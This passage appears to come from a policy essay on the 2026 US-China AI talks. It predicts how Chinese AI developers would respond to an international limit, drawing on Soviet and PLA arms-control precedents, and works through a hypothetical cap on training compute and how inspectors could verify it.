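On 10 November Bessent said he expected the US and China to share their methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This was the agenda item closest to a limit on developers, although sharing test methods is a much smaller step than either side letting the other test its models.

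Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent said they had agreed that AI should never start a major military operation without human involvement, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). China's Foreign Ministry was more cautious. It spoke of preventing security risks and keeping the technology under human control but mentioned no specific restriction on military systems, according to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*. Xi had agreed with President Joe Biden in November 2024 that humans should control the use of nuclear weapons, so the broader commitment Bessent described would be new if China confirmed it. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor the agreement.

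Trump's own position was unclear. At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen, he said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology, according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). The same day, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*, Fox News reported him as saying that he and Xi both wanted regulations. That week his administration restricted Chinese companies' remote access to American AI chips, which many had been renting in foreign data centers.

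United Daily News' *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a report from Taiwan, gives 27 November as the agreed date for the next exchange. It isn't clear whether the meeting took place or what it produced. The agenda that officials had publicly described didn't include a cap on training compute, a pause or foreign evaluators. By the end of 2026, no international limit had bound a Chinese AI developer, so the four predictions that follow are inferred from how weapons makers behaved. They can overlap, since a firm might help write a limit and then obey it.

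### Shaping China's position from inside

Soviet weapons makers were represented on the Big Five through the VPK, and they helped write konversiya in a form they could accept. China's weapons establishment had an officer on the test-ban delegation. If Chinese AI firms followed this pattern, they would say little against a limit in public and try to shape its level, definitions and exemptions before the government agreed to anything.

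The firms' main asset would be information. To negotiate a cap, an official has to know how much compute Chinese models use and how many Huawei chips do the work of one Nvidia chip. Most of the people who know this are the firms' own engineers. Soviet diplomats had the same problem when they relied on generals to tell them how many missiles of one kind were equivalent to one of another.

But Chinese firms don't seem to have a formal role in the talks. Vice Premier He Lifeng runs them alongside negotiations on tariffs and rare earths, and if he wants a trade deal, he may have little patience with a laboratory's objections. He could also get a second opinion much more easily than Shevardnadze could, because universities and state laboratories train large models too, and competing firms have good reason to point out each other's exaggerations. Foreign researchers can also examine the many Chinese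 models whose weights are public. Huawei would probably be the most influential of the five firms, because the government needs its chips whatever it decides about models.

The Foreign Ministry's September rejection of a slowdown suited the developers, but it is weak evidence that they influenced the decision. China's leaders have their own reasons for wanting to catch up with the United States, just as the Soviet General Staff had its own for wanting modern missiles. The newsletter AI Safety in China summarizes a Chinese expert who supports exchanging incident reports and testing methods but says China wouldn't accept compliance rules "defined unilaterally by the US". Developers who fear foreign inspectors would welcome that condition, but so would a diplomat with no ties to them, so it isn't good evidence of their influence either.

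If China accepted a cap that its leading developers already exceeded, with no exemption or delay for them, that would be strong evidence against this prediction. The evidence would be stronger still if those developers learned of the offer only after their government had made it, as Soviet officers did with the Oka missile.

### Complying when ordered

Gorbachev gave up the Oka missile and cut back the Skif space laser, and the designers stopped work. Jiang Zemin told the PLA to close its businesses, and it gave up most of the commercial ones. Both leaders could dismiss the people who might have refused. Xi is at least as powerful within his system as Jiang was, so a Chinese AI firm seems likely to obey a clear public order to stop a particular training run.

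Private capital doesn't make this much less likely. Alibaba had billions of dollars from foreign shareholders when regulators cracked down on it, and the shareholders could do little except sell. According to press reports in September 2025, China's internet regulator told large technology companies, including Alibaba, to stop buying a type of Nvidia chip that companies short of computing power would normally want.

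American officials later noticed few Chinese orders for a better chip, the H200. Bessent attributed this to China's efforts to build its own chips, which he thought were "probably many years behind", AsiaOne reports. If buyers were holding back because Beijing wanted them to, they were giving up a better chip to support a national policy. But some may have doubted that Washington would keep allowing the sales, so the small number of orders isn't enough to tell whether buyers were obeying Beijing.

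Some Chinese AI firms can move abroad, which Soviet plant directors could never do. Manus, an AI company with Chinese founders, moved its headquarters to Singapore in 2025, and the American company Meta agreed to buy it that December. The Chinese government then opened a review of the sale. A small team can leave much more easily than a missile plant, though Huawei and the telephone companies can't leave at all. A strict limit might therefore drive some of the best engineers abroad while every firm that stayed obeyed it.

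To reject this prediction, investigators would have to find that a firm continued prohibited work after a specific public order, that officials knew, and that its managers kept their jobs. A few local evasions wouldn't be enough, since Jiang's order largely worked despite some. A rush of founders to Singapore would also count against the prediction, because their firms would have escaped the order without breaking it.

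### Restricted work with official protection

Biopreparat continued banned research inside a civilian agency with the approval of the Soviet state, which had signed the ban. The missile exporters are a milder precedent because they kept selling parts that nobody had clearly forbidden. If China signed an AI limit that its leaders did not fully believe in, a few trusted organizations might continue the restricted work while the Foreign Ministry reported full compliance.

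AI would suit this arrangement in some ways. A training run looks much like any other heavy use of a data center, and the same chips can serve civilian and military users at different times of day. American officials already allege that Chinese models have helped with cyberattacks, but an attack does not show whether the model used was larger than a treaty allowed. The PLA also has well over a thousand AI suppliers to choose from, according to the CSET figures.

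Ordinary commercial firms would be bad places to hide cheating, though, because their engineers change jobs, publish papers and talk to competitors, and their customers want to see the newest model. Keeping a secret like Biopreparat's requires a closed workforce, and it would be easier at a state-owned defense group or a military institute than at DeepSeek. The most likely form of cheating is therefore that the famous private firms comply and let inspectors in, while a closed state laboratory that inspectors never see uses the firms' published methods.

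The missile trade suggests that Beijing could also get around an agreement without a secret program, by complying only with a narrow definition of its terms. If a treaty limited "civilian" training runs, for example, the PLA would not need to hide its own. If it limited runs inside China, firms could rent chips abroad, at least where the new American rule doesn't apply.

One clean inspection would be weak evidence against this prediction, because it could leave out military sites. Western visitors to Biopreparat never entered the Defense Ministry's institutes. It would be strong evidence against the prediction if inspectors had access to military and state-owned data centers for several years and the records matched the number of chips China had made and imported. Testimony from former employees that their laboratories had respected a limit inspectors couldn't check would also be strong evidence.

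### Firms divide over the limit

Soviet industrialists split in 1991, when Tizyakov joined the coup and Volsky's rival union looked for a future in private ownership. The PLA also split over giving up its businesses. Chinese AI firms have stronger reasons to disagree with one another, because they compete for the same customers and make their money in different ways.

A cap would stop some firms before they caught up with the Americans. Ren Zhengfei told The New York Times that it was "just a matter of time" before China surpassed the United States, according to *What is the real variable in China-US ties in the AI era?*, a Global Times opinion article. A company that believes this has little reason to accept a cap while it is behind. Huawei would have a second objection, since smaller training runs might reduce its chip sales. The article nevertheless proposes cooperation on model safety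 testing and cybercrime, neither of which would keep China behind.

Other firms might be relieved by limits. Training a leading model costs a great deal, and it is hard to make a profit while having to match every competitor's next model. Zhipu's shareholders might prefer a rule that lets it sell the models it has. Alibaba earns money when customers run models on its cloud, so it could do well even if nobody trained larger ones. DeepSeek is known for getting good results from limited hardware, a skill that would be more valuable under a cap.

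These are guesses based on the firms' businesses, and none of the five has publicly taken a position on a compute cap. If they disagree about one, the split may not be visible. Because they depend on the same regulator for permission to release products, they may sign the same public statement, as they did in December 2024, even if they tell the regulator different things in private. The Soviet split became open only when the central government was collapsing, and China's central government seems in no danger of collapse.

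The prediction would be wrong if a cap became a serious proposal and every developer lobbied in the same direction, regardless of its costs and its distance from the frontier. Evidence of this would have to come from leaked documents or later interviews, because developers could present a united front in public whether or not they agreed in private.

### A cap on training compute, worked through

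The predictions are easier to compare using a specific limit. Suppose the United States and China agree to ban anyone from using more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train a model, and to let each other's inspectors check. Both the number and the agreement are hypothetical.

For most language models, the operations needed for the main training run are roughly

*C* = 6 × *N* × *D*

where *N* is the number of parameters the model uses for each piece of text and *D* is the number of tokens, or fragments of words, in the training data. DeepSeek published both for V3, its model of December 2024. It used 37 billion parameters at a time and 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, one-thirtieth of the cap. Its later models presumably used more.

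An inspector could check this figure against the hardware. DeepSeek reported that training V3 took about 2.8 million hours of Nvidia H800 chip time. Dividing the operations by the time gives about 330 trillion operations per second for each chip, roughly a third of its rated speed at a common level of precision, which is normal for a large training run. If a firm had performed ten times as many operations as it declared, its chips would appear to have run at about 3 percent of their rated speed, and the inspector would ask how the firm had used them.

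The check works only for chips the inspector knows about. At the same speed, one chip running for 100 days performs about 2.9 × 10²¹ operations, so breaking the cap in secret would take about 35,000 hidden chips running for that long, plus the electricity and cooling they need. A stricter cap would be easier to evade, since breaking one ten times lower would take only 3,500 chips.

A state-owned group such as China Telecom would probably be involved before China signed anything. Officials would ask it what Chinese data centers could do, and it could suggest definitions that left out its most valuable projects. Once the leadership decided, the group's executives would get the order from the people who had appointed them. They would have little reason to refuse, because the cap would not affect the phone business that brings in most of the group's revenue. They could also reasonably expect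 something in return, perhaps contracts to build the monitoring system.

That last possibility would be a problem for the inspectors. China Telecom rents computing power to other organizations, so the government might well ask it to measure its customers' use. It would then be reporting on itself, as Biopreparat did, and on its competitors and possibly the army. The army could do a training run in a closed building on the same network, and China Telecom's managers might not know what it was for.

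A private developer such as DeepSeek would have much less say before the cap was set. It might send an expert to a meeting or ask friendly officials in its home province to speak for it, but nobody would have to listen. It would care more about the cap's details than China Telecom would, because the cap would affect its main activity. It would very likely still obey a direct order, because it needs the government's permission to offer its models to the Chinese public.

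DeepSeek would have strong reasons to look for gaps in the definition, and using most of them would be legal. It could improve its methods to get more from each operation. It could use more computing power when the model answers questions, which a cap on training doesn't cover. It could also start from a model that another developer had trained. If one firm used 9 × 10²⁵ operations and published the weights, another could add the same amount and stay under the cap, even though the finished model had taken 1.8 × 10²⁶. To prevent this, the agreement would have to count the operations used to train any earlier models that a new one was built from. Developers who publish their weights would then have an interest in how negotiators defined those earlier models.

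Whether DeepSeek welcomed the cap would depend on how its training compute compared with its American rivals' when the agreement took effect. Suppose its largest model had used 3 × 10²⁵ operations and the best American model 3 × 10²⁶. DeepSeek could still more than triple its training compute, while the Americans could not increase theirs. If it had been increasing compute fourfold each year and kept that pace, it would reach the cap in about ten months, and until then the agreement would help it catch up. After that, its view of the cap would depend on whether the Americans could keep using the model that exceeded it. If they could, DeepSeek would be limited to a third of its rival's training compute and would have the same complaint as Huawei. If they had to withdraw the model, the two would be level, and DeepSeek might become one of the cap's strongest supporters.

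China Telecom, which is state-owned, would be less sensitive to this clause because it has other businesses and could hope for compensation. DeepSeek, a private developer with a weaker tie to the state, would therefore probably have stronger views about the treaty, but China Telecom would have a better chance of getting its views into the text. An inspector might need only a good definition and the records of known chips at DeepSeek, but at China Telecom would have to get into buildings that the Chinese government might not admit exist.
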